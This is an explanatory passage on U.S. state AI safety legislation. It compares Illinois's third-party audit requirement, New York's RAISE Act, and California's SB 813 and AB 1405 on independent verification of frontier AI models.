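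These rules address some of the difficulties that METR faced, but they don't require the auditor to measure anything. Under the Illinois law, each developer describes its own thresholds and how it assesses them, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. If that framework specified a threshold, a fixed set of tests and a 95% upper bound, an auditor could find that the developer had used the wrong formula or left out a run. If the framework only required the developer to look for "significant" capabilities, the auditor would have little to check. In either case, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the threshold is in the right place.

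MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. New York's RAISE Act will not add to the demand for auditors, because negotiators removed a similar requirement after heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

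California comes closer to covering measurement but makes it voluntary. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, a state agency has until 2028 to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An approved organisation could compute an upper bound, and the agency could make sound statistics a condition of approval. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

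But SB 813 does not require developers to hire such an organisation before releasing a model, set a capability level, or require a restriction after a bad result. The main legal incentive to hire one is that an audit that followed the recognised standards counts as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.
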